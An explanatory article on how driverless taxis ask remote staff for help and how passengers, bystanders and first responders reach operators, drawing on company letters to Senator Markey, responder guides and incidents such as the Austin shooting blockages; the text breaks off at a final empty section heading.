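# Help requests for robotaxis raised by passengers, bystanders and first responders

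## How a driverless car asks for help, and when people have to ask instead

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, had about 3,000 of them on the road in early 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to deal with situations such as a road closure that the software cannot interpret or a police officer who wants the car moved.

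Usually the car's own software contacts the remote staff. People can also ask for help. A passenger can press a support button, a firefighter can ring the company's hotline, and a passer-by can dial 911 about a car that has stopped in the road. How important these calls are depends on what the car can detect by itself and whether anyone at the remote centre is watching.

### The basic terms

An automated driving system, or ADS, drives the car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Under the SAE definitions,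 passengers have no part in the task, either as drivers or as people who stand ready to take over.

A robotaxi's ADS therefore has to handle its own failures too. When a trip cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so depending on the fault and the conditions, it may move out of the traffic lane or stop in its path.

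Remote assistance is guidance that a person elsewhere gives to the ADS, which keeps control of the driving. In remote driving, that person directly controls the car's motion. The distinction comes largely from a best-practice document by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body (AVSC, 2023). Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, led that work, according to Interiano's letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Markey had written to seven companies in February 2026 to ask about their remote staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes on the safety of these vehicles, finds the distinction less clear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

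Rider support staff, who talk to passengers, have another separate role. The consortium divides remote work into dealing with vehicles and dealing with people, and it doesn't count customer support as remote assistance, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses the term more broadly, to include advice to a vehicle's occupants and other road users. Under the American division, the person who answers a passenger's call may not be able to send advice to the car.

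### From an odd set of cones to an answer

*Fleet response* (2024), Waymo's public account of how its cars get help, gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to a remote agent. Waymo told Markey that the ADS also sends requests when it could proceed with confidence, as an added safeguard.

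Software then matches the request with an available agent who is trained and certified for that type of question. Some questions are only about whether the cabin is empty or clean, while others require a path around an obstacle. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. For the cones, the agent may only need to identify the closed lane. In harder cases, the agent asks the car to use a particular lane or proposes a path for the ADS to evaluate.

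The ADS keeps driving and taking in new information while it waits for an answer. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent has answered. When advice arrives, on average within seconds of the request, the ADS checks it against current conditions and then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo has published a video in which the car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The agent returns to a common pool to await a request from another car. If the car stops, it may later set off again by itself. Otherwise, Waymo sends roadside assistance staff to recover it in person.

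The companies' safety argument relies heavily on that last check by the ADS, which has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. One incident cannot establish a failure rate, but this one suggests, as one might expect, that the ADS can reject advice only when it conflicts with something the ADS has itself detected and interpreted correctly.

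Other companies handle requests slightly differently. A Motional car typically comes to a safe stop, then sends its request with a proposed plan, which the agent approves or replaces. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest driving choices that could take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even when nobody answers, so a truck that gets no reply might pull off the freeway. The reasons for requests also change as the software improves. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for roughly 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

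In all these designs, something on board must first register that the situation is out of the ordinary, an event the consortium calls a "trigger". Without a trigger, the car doesn't request help, and the certified agent with the rewindable video never sees the scene.

### Who can open a session, and whether anyone is watching

If nothing triggers a car's request for help, someone watching from the remote centre could still notice the problem. The replies that Markey received between 17 February and 26 March 2026 are the best public evidence on whether anyone is watching.

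Waymo was the most explicit that its agents give advice only when the ADS requests it. They "are not passively monitoring a vehicle or group of vehicles" to spot when a car needs intervention. In its public post of the same day, Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole duration. About 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 cars, so they could hardly watch every car continuously anyway. Waymo also describes in its letter an Event Response Team of senior remote staff in the United States, who handle collisions, speak with police and riders, and coordinate towing. It does not explain there how a call from a rider or an officer reaches that team.

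Tesla answered that it uses remote assistance "only when the Tesla ADS or a rider requests help", which makes it the only one of the seven to name a passenger as someone who can start a session. Its operators watch a queue of help requests, but they cannot connect to a car at will, and internal software assigns each connection. Tesla mentions two-way audio for a rider's request but ties advice on the car's path to requests from the ADS, so it is unclear whether a rider's call can lead directly to new instructions for the car.

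Zoox's reply is less clear. The company wrote that its remote group "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", and then that the staff are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends them a request. The two statements can both be true, since a person can watch a fleet without taking part in any one car's decisions, but Zoox did not specify what its monitoring involves. EUCAD's *Remote management operations* (2024), a set of slides from a European symposium on automated driving, treats remote monitoring as a separate function in which staff follow the state of the vehicle, identify issues and respond promptly. Zoox's staff might notice a stranded car that has sent no request if they do this, but they might not if they only see a map of cars and their status.

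The letters from May Mobility, Nuro, Motional and Aurora describe no way for a rider or an emergency worker to open a session. Aurora would not be expected to have a button for riders, because its trucks carry freight. Motional said its agents have no access to cabin cameras or audio, so a passenger who needs to speak to someone has to reach other staff. May Mobility referred to the rate at which its remote team "initiates sessions", which might mean that staff can open one unprompted. It might equally be loose phrasing, because the rest of the letter describes agents responding to choices that the vehicle proposes.

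These companies may still have support lines that they didn't mention in their letters, since Markey had asked about the people who advise vehicles. With the possible exception of Zoox, no company claimed that its remote staff watch each car for trouble that the car has not reported.

Automatic alerts catch some of the problems that a car does not recognise. Waymo designs its collision alerts to reach remote operators in about 100 milliseconds, and it promises riders on its help page that Support will make contact after a detected collision. Waymo and Motional also monitor the data connection to their cars. Companies may well have other alerts, such as one for a car that has stood still too long, but the letters contain no full list. An agent already connected for another reason could also notice a problem. Without an alert or a connected agent who notices, remote staff will learn of a problem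 the car does not recognise only if a person reports it. This is an inference from the companies' descriptions, none of which states it directly. The industry has made some provision for such cases through AVSC (2020), which gives guidance on how a passenger who perceives an emergency can start a call or make the car stop.

### What the car has detected when a person calls

The purpose of a person's call depends on how much the ADS has already detected. In the simplest case it has detected nothing, and the call may be the first notice remote staff get. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent requests for assistance are not a safety concern in themselves, and that the danger is a car that fails to call when it should and is "driving confused without realizing it". *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which collects incidents from public records and news reports,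 includes a mild example from San Francisco, where police in 2022 noticed a driverless car travelling at night without headlights and pulled it over. Going by the published summary, the car had not detected the problem.

At other times the ADS has detected a problem, and may have requested help, but the car remains stopped. Waymo tells riders that Support will contact them soon after an unexpected stop and that they can also call immediately. Staff learn little from such a call about whether a problem exists, but they can learn facts that no ADS request contains, such as that the passenger feels unsafe. Those facts may change how urgently they treat the case.

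The most awkward stops are those that meet the ADS's own safety standard but get in other people's way. The SAE definition permits this, since a car that halts in its lane can count as having reached a minimal risk condition. Tandon and colleagues recount that during severe weather in Austin, Texas, several robotaxis pulled over as designed and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene of a mass shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Both cases support the paper's argument that stopping lowers the risk of a collision but doesn't guarantee that the car will not obstruct people. An ADS that has stopped as designed may have no unresolved question to send to an agent, even when a paramedic needs the car moved.

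Some incidents are hard to classify. It is unclear from the published account of the Austin shooting whether the car had already requested help, so the problem may have been slow assistance as much as a design that misjudged what was safe. Tandon and colleagues looked specifically for stops that caused problems, and they describe their list as a small sample. It shows that such stops happen, but it can't establish how often. The companies' figures would help, but all seven declined to tell Markey how frequently their vehicles receive remote assistance.

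To a bystander, a stopped car that has requested help can look exactly like one that has not. Either may have its hazard lights flashing, and a caller cannot tell whether someone is already working on the problem. A call from the public is therefore weak evidence that the car failed to detect a problem.

Passengers can reach rider support with buttons in the car or through the company's app. Police officers, firefighters and paramedics can call a hotline that the company keeps for first responders and dispatchers, and in some cars they can also speak to remote staff over a voice link. Bystanders mostly rely on their own phones to call the company or 911.

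## How passengers call for help from inside the car

A robotaxi passenger who thinks something is wrong can speak to the company's staff or ask the car to pull over. These are the two options in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's guidance, and Waymo and Tesla provide a separate control for each. In an emergency, a passenger can therefore request a stop without waiting for an agent to answer.

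### Support buttons and pull-over controls

A Waymo passenger can tap Support on the in-car screen or call from the phone app, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Rider support answers at any hour. To call from the app, the passenger opens the Help tab and taps "Get help", then "Call", according to Waymo's *Contact Support*. The app also offers chat for simple questions and email for matters that can wait a day. Waymo advises passengers who can't get through to keep a phone handy so that staff can call them. The agents' software stores passengers' phone numbers, according to Let's Talk Autonomous Driving's *Waymo Is Designed for Passengers, Not Drivers*, an undated public-education page.

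To end a Waymo ride early, the passenger taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and the passenger can cancel the request in the meantime. Unless the ride is almost over, Support may call in to check that everything is all right, so a pull-over request can also alert staff. Passengers can also change the destination in the app, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. Waymo doesn't allow passengers to use any other controls in the car, including the steering wheel and pedals.

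The pull-over control on the screen seems to have become harder to find. Waymo used to describe a "Pull over" button on the passenger screen itself, and reporters were still quoting that wording in January 2025. The current instructions place it under cabin preferences, the menu for temperature, legroom and audio, where a frightened passenger might not think to look.

Waymo passengers who feel threatened can dial 911 from within the app, which also sends an urgent notification to rider support, a company spokesperson told Jalopnik for *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. They can also ask an agent to call 911 for them. Waymo warned in a 2024 help page that the car might stay where it was until the police arrived. Pulling over would be little use to someone whose car is surrounded, but the spokesperson also suggested changing the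 destination or adding a stop. That would help only if the car could still move, and the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport* (2025) mentions reports of pedestrians harassing riders by blocking the car's path.

Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* similarly tells passengers to tap "Support" on the touchscreen or in the app, after which a representative connects through the screen. If the car is still moving after a collision, passengers are told to tap "Pull Over", which stops the car and then connects them to customer support. Waymo, by contrast, says only that its staff "may" call after a pull-over request.

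The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a physical Stop button on the ceiling between the dome lights, for emergencies only. Pressing it requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. The car presumably keeps moving until it has somewhere to stop.

In the early days of Tesla's service, an employee rode along as a safety monitor and had a "Stop in Lane" control, while passengers could only call support or ask the car to pull over, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. There is a good reason not to give passengers an instant stop: a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that keeps going. But a pull-over request relies on the ADS to choose a place and drive there, and the passenger may be calling because the ADS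 is driving badly.

A ride in Dallas in April 2026 shows how both controls can fall short. A Tesla robotaxi missed its exit, drove onto a highway and then tried to pull over while other traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, according to the passenger's post in the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. His wording suggests that the car began pulling over by itself. The screen showed that it was looking for a safe location. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later, leaving the passenger with nobody to talk to while the car looked for somewhere to stop.

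Zoox passengers can press an "emergency call button" overhead, on the screen or in the app, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg in *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a story carried by Transport Topics. A support representative answers and contacts emergency services if necessary. The spokesperson described only the call, so it is unclear whether the button also stops the car.

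MOIA, a German company testing automated vehicles with safety drivers still on board, gives passengers separate buttons for ordinary questions and emergencies. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes a support button with a phone icon above the seat and a red SOS/Stop button next to it. Both connect the passenger to the fleet control centre. MOIA warns that it may exclude passengers from the test for misusing the red button or for repeatedly using the support button unnecessarily.

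A warning like that keeps the line free for urgent calls, but it may also discourage a passenger who is unsure whether the vehicle is behaving normally. Waymo, by contrast, invites passengers to call at any time. One Los Angeles rider told Bloomberg that she pressed the call button because she had stepped in dog mess just before her car arrived. The call was minor, but without it the company might have learned of the problem only from the next passenger. Staff thanked her and said the car would go back to its depot after the trip.

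### Mike Johns and the parking lot in Scottsdale

The best-known call between a robotaxi passenger and an agent took place on 9 December 2024. Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant from the Los Angeles area, had ordered a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, to take him to Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport. Near the pickup point, the car began to circle a parking lot, going round eight times according to his LinkedIn post, which Gizmodo's *LA Man Says He Almost Missed His Flight* reproduces.

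Johns at first suspected a friend's prank and only later became alarmed, he told Lake (2025) in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. By the fourth loop he was getting dizzy. *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (ABC13, 2025) reports that he also wondered whether he would have to climb into the driver's seat if the car reached a tenth loop.

His video captures part of his conversation with an agent, who spoke through the car's speakers. He told her that he had a flight to catch and couldn't get out, and asked whether someone had hacked the car. She told him to open the Waymo app and go to the "My Trip" section, but he cut her off and asked her to stop the car herself, according to the car website The Autopian, which reviewed the video. She said she could not control the car but was trying to pull it over. Two screens in the cabin then showed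 that the car was "temporarily pausing" the ride and "finding a spot".

The car stopped, and Waymo later took Johns to the airport, where he caught his flight. Early reports that he had missed it were wrong, and the Los Angeles Times published a correction. Waymo put the delay at just over five minutes, while Johns estimated five to seven. The company did not charge him. It said a regular software update had since fixed the problem, but did not answer Ars Technica's question about whether the update fixed that one location or a more general routing fault.

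#### Who noticed first

Several news reports mistakenly said that Johns called for help. The Los Angeles Times described the video as his call to report the circling, and Carscoops wrote that he had contacted customer support. The mistake is easy to make because the clip shows a worried passenger explaining a problem to an agent.

However, the first-hand evidence makes it fairly safe to conclude that Waymo, not Johns, opened the conversation. Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot* quotes the agent telling Johns in the video, "I received notification that your car might be experiencing some routing issue." ABC Action News' *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles* reports that Johns told CNN he had not contacted support and that Waymo had recognised the issue and called him through the car. He also told Lake that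 the agent had started speaking "all of a sudden". Johns was publicly critical of Waymo and had no obvious reason to credit it with a call he had made.

It is unclear whether Waymo noticed the problem before Johns did. He was puzzled by the second loop, but no public account gives the time of the notification, and it is unclear what triggered it. Let's Talk Autonomous Driving describes a dashboard where Waymo's remote specialists are notified of situations that need attention, based on each car's checks of its own systems. The agent's notification may have come from something similar, or from separate software that spotted the repeated route. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the car failed to recognise its own trouble.

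#### How the car came to stop

Reporters disagree about how much the agent achieved. Lake wrote that she could do little to stop the car, and the Los Angeles Times wrote that she seemed to struggle. Perez and Fioresi, in *Man nearly misses flight as self-driving Waymo taxi drives around parking lot*, wrote that she got the car under control after a few minutes. ABC13 reported instead that Johns worked out a fix. The Autopian disputed that the agent struggled, because in the video the car stops seconds after Johns asks.

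Waymo says rider support stopped the circling. It told Ars Technica more cautiously, in a report reposted in Kowatek's *I'm getting dizzy*, that the agent "did help initiate maneuvers that helped resolve the issue", so other staff or the ADS itself could also have played a part. The messages on the screens are consistent with the agent sending a pull-over request, but Johns might have triggered the same messages by tapping in the app. According to his spokesperson, he was "not immediately aware" of the pull-over button and so had no chance to use it before he spoke to the agent. He could still have tapped it during the call, though The Autopian saw no tap in the video.

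The agent probably got the car to stop. The public record does not show which command she used or whether she had to ask a colleague for it. She said that she could not control the car and that she was trying to pull it over, and both could be true if she could request a stop but could not steer.

#### The instruction to open the app

The agent's request annoyed Johns more than almost anything else. He told Lake that "this problem is between you and the car, not my phone". The Autopian's writer suspected she was about to point him to the pull-over button, which would have done what he wanted, and argued that he had never really been trapped. This is plausible, because if a remote request could stop the car, the passenger's button probably would have too.

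But the button could help Johns only if he knew about it, and he was an AI consultant who had already ridden in a Waymo once. Passengers can also reasonably expect a company that has just announced a fault in its car to deal with it without their help. Asking Johns to find a menu in the app made sense if the agent's tools were limited, but nobody had explained that to him beforehand.

Johns was unsure afterwards whether he had spoken to a person. When he asked whether Waymo would pay for a missed flight, the agent did not answer directly, and he took her for a scripted program. Waymo says that all its rider support staff are trained human operators. His doubt may have made the call harder, since a passenger who thinks he is talking to a machine has less reason to follow instructions that seem irrelevant.

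### When the passenger does raise the alarm

In a clearer example of a request started by a person, Tyler Crawford, a passenger in Austin, Texas, filmed himself calling Waymo support to report that his car was on the wrong side of the road (Samuels, *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*). He wrote that the car headed towards oncoming vehicles after it entered a construction zone.

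The representative tried to transfer Crawford to another team, but the transfer went badly. Crawford can be heard asking whether anyone could hear him, then saying he would get out and sort it out himself. He said it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could actively help. This is his own account, and Waymo had not replied to Samuels when she published it.

Crawford's call suggests that the person who answers a Support call cannot always deal with a problem in the car's driving. The passenger may be transferred to someone else and have to describe the problem again, and the connection can fail during the transfer. However, calling lets the passenger explain what is wrong, which pressing "Pull over" does not. Crawford could tell staff that the car was travelling the wrong way.

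Passengers are better at describing what a car is doing than explaining why. Johns suspected a prank, then hackers, while the agent's information pointed to a routing problem. In a similar case described by Gizmodo, a Waymo in Los Angeles drove off just as the site's reporter was about to get in, then stopped for him in a turn lane. He could tell that this was a worse place to board, but not why the car had stopped there. An agent doesn't need a correct diagnosis from the passenger, though, if the agent can see the car's surroundings or pass the report to someone who can.

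A passenger may also decide not to call because staff seem likely to know about the problem already. Waymo has told riders on its roadside assistance page that it monitors "all of our active cars". This most likely refers to automatic checks on each car's status, since Waymo told Senator Markey that its remote agents do not passively watch vehicles for trouble. But a passenger could easily read it as a promise that somebody is watching the road, and might let the car circle a parking lot several times before calling for help.

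Even an inattentive passenger might help by complaining when the car malfunctions. In December 2024, according to Gizmodo, Jalopnik reported on another Waymo in Arizona, with nobody on board, that appeared to be stuck in a roundabout and circled at least 37 times.

### Passengers who cannot call

Some passengers can use one means of calling but not another. For deaf and hard-of-hearing riders, Waymo's cars show spoken trip updates as text and display a message when Support needs to call, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Riders can also reach Support by text. Riders who are blind or have low vision can use the phone app with a screen reader and choose a fuller spoken description of the ride. A blind passenger would still need to know that the app has a pull-over option, which Johns did not know.

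The wheelchair-accessible vehicles that Waymo offers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have human drivers, so passengers can ask the driver for help rather than contact remote staff.

A passenger whose phone is dead can't use the app or its 911 button, but still has the car's own screen. If a Waymo agent can't connect through the car, they will try the passenger's phone, so a passenger with a dead phone and a failed in-car connection would have no direct way to reach Waymo. Language can also be a barrier, because Waymo offers app support by phone, chat and email in English.

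When passengers are unconscious or badly hurt, the company has to initiate contact. Waymo's staff contact the cabin after a detected collision and call emergency services. Tesla's support staff speak through the cabin's speakers and will dial 911 if nobody responds. Neither arrangement requires the passenger to act, but both start with a crash that the car has detected, and a heart attack on a smooth ride gives the car much less to detect.

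Unresponsive passengers are usually just asleep, but it is hard to tell sleep from illness remotely. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a party in Los Angeles. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended, according to Transport Topics. He was fine, and said the response made him more likely to use Waymo. The delay could have been disastrous if he had stopped breathing, although it is unclear when the assistant first tried to reach him.

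Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, told Bloomberg that Austin recorded 99 such "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there. When the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the incident as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials also said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025, but San Francisco did not release its own figures and the companies do not publish theirs.

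The low hospital rate means that on most of these calls, an ambulance or fire crew responds to someone who only needs to be woken up. A taxi driver could do that by shouting or shaking the passenger. Remote staff have only speakers and cabin cameras, and the cameras may not show whether the passenger is breathing. Company protocols often require staff to call 911 when the passenger doesn't answer.

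Staff can sometimes step in before a passenger asks for help. In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in the back of a Waymo. The car had detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911. The assistant could only talk to her and send for help.

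## How police, firefighters and paramedics reach the operator

First responders can ask a robotaxi company for things it won't give a passenger, including control of the car. They may need the car to stay still while they treat someone inside, or to move out of an ambulance's way. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how to make these requests for its Jaguar I-PACE cars. Other operators publish their own guides, and the procedures differ enough to confuse an officer who has learned only one.

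### Calling Waymo

Waymo runs a 24-hour toll-free hotline for first responders. Waymo asks callers to identify themselves and their agency, and to give the car's number, licence plate and whatever they know about its location. A dispatcher can call on behalf of a crew, though the crew may first have to radio in the plate number.

Someone standing next to the car can instead scan a QR code without opening the car. The code is on the driver and passenger side windows, beside the mirrors. It leads to the same hotline, so it saves the caller from looking up the number but doesn't help if the hotline is busy.

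Responders can also speak to Waymo's staff from inside the car. When a responder presses any of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel, staff call the vehicle, unless they have already done so. Despite the buttons' name, the ADS stays on until staff agree to release it.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey doesn't make clear how an officer's call reaches the Event Response Team, but the guide partly explains it. Remote assistance agents transfer first responders to event response staff, who confirm that the car will stay stopped and explain how to disengage the ADS, cut the power or drive the car manually. Waymo doesn't specify whether a hotline call goes directly to event response or to another agent first.

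Sometimes the car contacts the operator's staff first. If it detects a police vehicle behind it with flashing lights, it should pull over and stay there for the whole stop. Staff can then lower the windows to talk to the officer, who tells them when the car may leave. If the car detects that it has been in a collision, it brakes to a full stop and alerts staff. In other cases, responders have to call the operator themselves.

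San Francisco's firefighters usually start by walking up to the car and trying to direct it with hand signals, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator that the agency prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. If that fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't reposition the car remotely, the company may release control to the firefighters, who drive it away.

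### Making sure the car will not move

A stopped robotaxi may set off again without warning, which is dangerous for a paramedic leaning into the cabin. Waymo's event response staff can confirm by voice that the car will stay where it is. The guide also states that the car will not drive itself if an airbag has deployed, a door is open, the car is in Park, or the parking brake is on.

Opening a door is the only one of these that is much use to a responder who hasn't reached Waymo, because a person can't operate the gear selector or parking brake while the ADS is in control. If the doors are locked, Waymo can unlock them remotely, and it advises responders to call if they have time and see no smoke, fire or sign that the battery is heating up. Responders who need to get in immediately should break a window. At least one door should then stay open until someone has turned the car off or cut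 its 12-volt supply. Waymo also recommends wheel chocks, because a car can roll even when nothing is driving it.

The best-known case of a robotaxi moving when it should have stayed still involved Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The driverless car hit her and stopped. It immediately opened a connection to Cruise's remote staff, but before they gave it any guidance, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Responders at the scene used the car's communication feature to ask for it to stay still.

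The link let staff hear about the crash almost immediately, but it didn't prevent the second movement because the ADS could act without waiting for them. A responder's request to hold the car can help only once staff receive it, and by then the Cruise car had already caused the most serious harm. In the first seconds after a crash, the pedestrian's safety depends on what the ADS does by itself.

Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), the company's equivalent of the Waymo guide, tells responders that its cars should remain stationary after a serious collision until Tesla's field team or the responders have finished at the scene. It also warns, in capital letters, that a car that isn't moving may still be in autonomous mode.

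### Manual takeover and the identity check

To drive a Waymo away, a responder needs the company's permission. The steps are as follows:

1. Contact staff through the hotline or the voice link in the car.
2. Identify yourself and ask staff to authorise manual mode. On the hotline, give the licence plate or location so that they release the right car.
3. Follow their instructions, which may include proving who you are.
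4. Try to change gear or turn the car on or off. If it responds, the ADS has let go and you can drive.

Waymo requires responders to supply "identification verification information, if requested", but doesn't explain in its guide what that information is or when staff will ask for it. Callers to the hotline give their own name and agency, and anybody on the pavement can scan the code on the window. Waymo may have good reason to be vague, since publishing the questions would help a thief prepare answers. But the vagueness also means an officer can't know beforehand how long the identity check will take.

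If nobody answers, responders may still clear the road. In an emergency, Waymo allows them to move the car by any appropriate means, but warns that doing so will probably damage its sensors. They would need a vehicle that can push or drag the car, which a police officer on foot does not have.

Tesla's instructions are much more specific. Callers give their name, agency and badge number, along with the car's location and its plate or identification number. If the car is in a dangerous position, they should first ask the representative to move it remotely. If that fails, they can request "vehicle control access". To get it, they must be in uniform and ready to hold a badge or official identification up to a camera on the pillar beside the door. The representative checks it and then releases the controls. This check is harder to fool than asking for a name, but it needs a working camera and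 connection, and an off-duty paramedic in ordinary clothes wouldn't qualify.

Scanning the QR code on a Waymo starts a call, but scanning the one in the bottom left corner of a Tesla's windshield opens the interaction plan, a document of more than 20 pages. An officer who followed Waymo's training and scanned a Tesla's code to reach a person would get this document instead. Officers can reach a person at Tesla by phoning or by touching the Support icon on one of the car's screens. During a traffic stop, the car should automatically lower its front windows and open the voice link.

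If a crew can't reach anyone, Tesla recommends "caging" the car by placing obstacles in front of it, behind it and at its sides, where its cameras can see them. Opening a cabin door and keeping it open should also make the car park.

Nobody can take manual control of Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), only a remote operator or Zoox's support team at the scene can switch off autonomous mode. Responders can phone, or talk through an audio system on the outside of the doors without getting in. If the car can't move under its own power, somebody has to tow it, preferably on a flatbed truck. If no Zoox staff are there to help, responders may push the 2,650 kg car with a vehicle's push bumper, though this could damage its sensors.

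Responders face more of these differences in a state with many operators. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state police's web page for responders, links to 18 interaction plans, some for freight trucks. Police officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) that companies' vehicles and operating procedures differ. Cities also differ in how prepared they are. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March 2026 San Antonio's police and fire departments had received training and quick-reference guidance, while Dallas was still working out its protocols.

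### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

The most closely documented case of first responders using their channel to a robotaxi operator came during a mass shooting near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. A gunman killed three people and wounded more than a dozen. The first 911 call came in at 1:58 am, according to The Austin Chronicle, and the city's police chief later said that police and paramedics responded within 57 seconds.

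About eight minutes later, according to EMS commander Roger Patterson, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. The car had been picking up a passenger nearby and was attempting a U-turn, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*. It stopped sideways across the road. A bystander filmed for nearly two minutes while people shouted at the car to go and a man suggested getting into it.

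A police officer appears about 30 seconds into the video and scans the QR code on the car's side with his phone. About 30 seconds later, he can climb into the front seat. He then takes nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage while talking with Waymo's staff. Waymo told Axios that the episode lasted under three minutes.

The published times are fairly consistent. The Texas Tribune reported that the officer had cleared the road within a minute and a half of arriving, which matches the video. Waymo's longer figure presumably includes some time before the bystander began filming. According to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), police told a council committee that the move "took a few minutes", which is vague enough to fit either figure.

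This was close to the best result the procedure could give, because an officer who knew about the code was there, staff answered quickly, and the car had a steering wheel. The officer still spent around a minute and a half on the car while people lay wounded nearby, and the ambulance had to take another route. A spokesperson for the ambulance service said the blockage had no significant effect on patient care. Its chief, Robert Luckritz, said he didn't believe it had affected patient outcomes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

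A local officer drove the car, but he could do so only because Waymo's staff were on the line to release it. Axios credited the rescue to the officer rather than to a remote agent. It is unclear why the staff didn't get the car to move by itself.

#### A second blockage, a few minutes later

At a council hearing on 29 April, responders described a longer problem that Axios and The Texas Tribune had not mentioned in their March reports. Minutes after the Nueces Street incident, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Four or five Waymos then queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them.

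Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on to the south while the traffic light cycled several times, battalion chief Matt Holmes told the hearing. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance, according to The Austin Chronicle. Council member Paige Ellis called this a poor use of police and paramedics' time in an emergency.

Waymo's figure of under three minutes covers only the single car on Nueces Street, so it doesn't measure the company's whole effect on the response that night. Nobody has published a comparable timeline for the cars at Guadalupe. That blockage held up more than one ambulance, and "several minutes" of hand signals plus the time needed for the call would make it longer than the better-known one on Nueces Street. City officials said at the hearing that patient care hadn't suffered, but The Austin Chronicle reported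 this assurance as applying to the initial blockage.

Waymo designs its cars to follow responders' usual instructions, and nobody would have needed to call if the cars at Guadalupe had done so. A red light can't fully explain why they didn't, because the light changed several times. Police lieutenant William White told the hearing that his department had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars obeyed traffic signals more readily than they obeyed officers directing traffic. Firefighters who know this might reasonably skip the hand signals and call the company, but with several cars in a row they would still have to explain which ones they meant.

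The cars perhaps shouldn't have been there, because Austin expects companies that receive an emergency geofencing message to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet from a major scene. Patterson said the area Waymo closed was significantly smaller. Ellis described a gap of about half an hour after dispatchers notified the companies, according to FOX 7 Austin.

Waymo didn't send anyone to the April hearing. Texas Public Radio reported that the company said it had already given city and state officials a detailed, confidential overview of the event, including lessons learned, and would improve its emergency response procedures. The public doesn't have the most useful facts, such as when Waymo's staff first learned about each of the cars.

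### What officials told federal regulators

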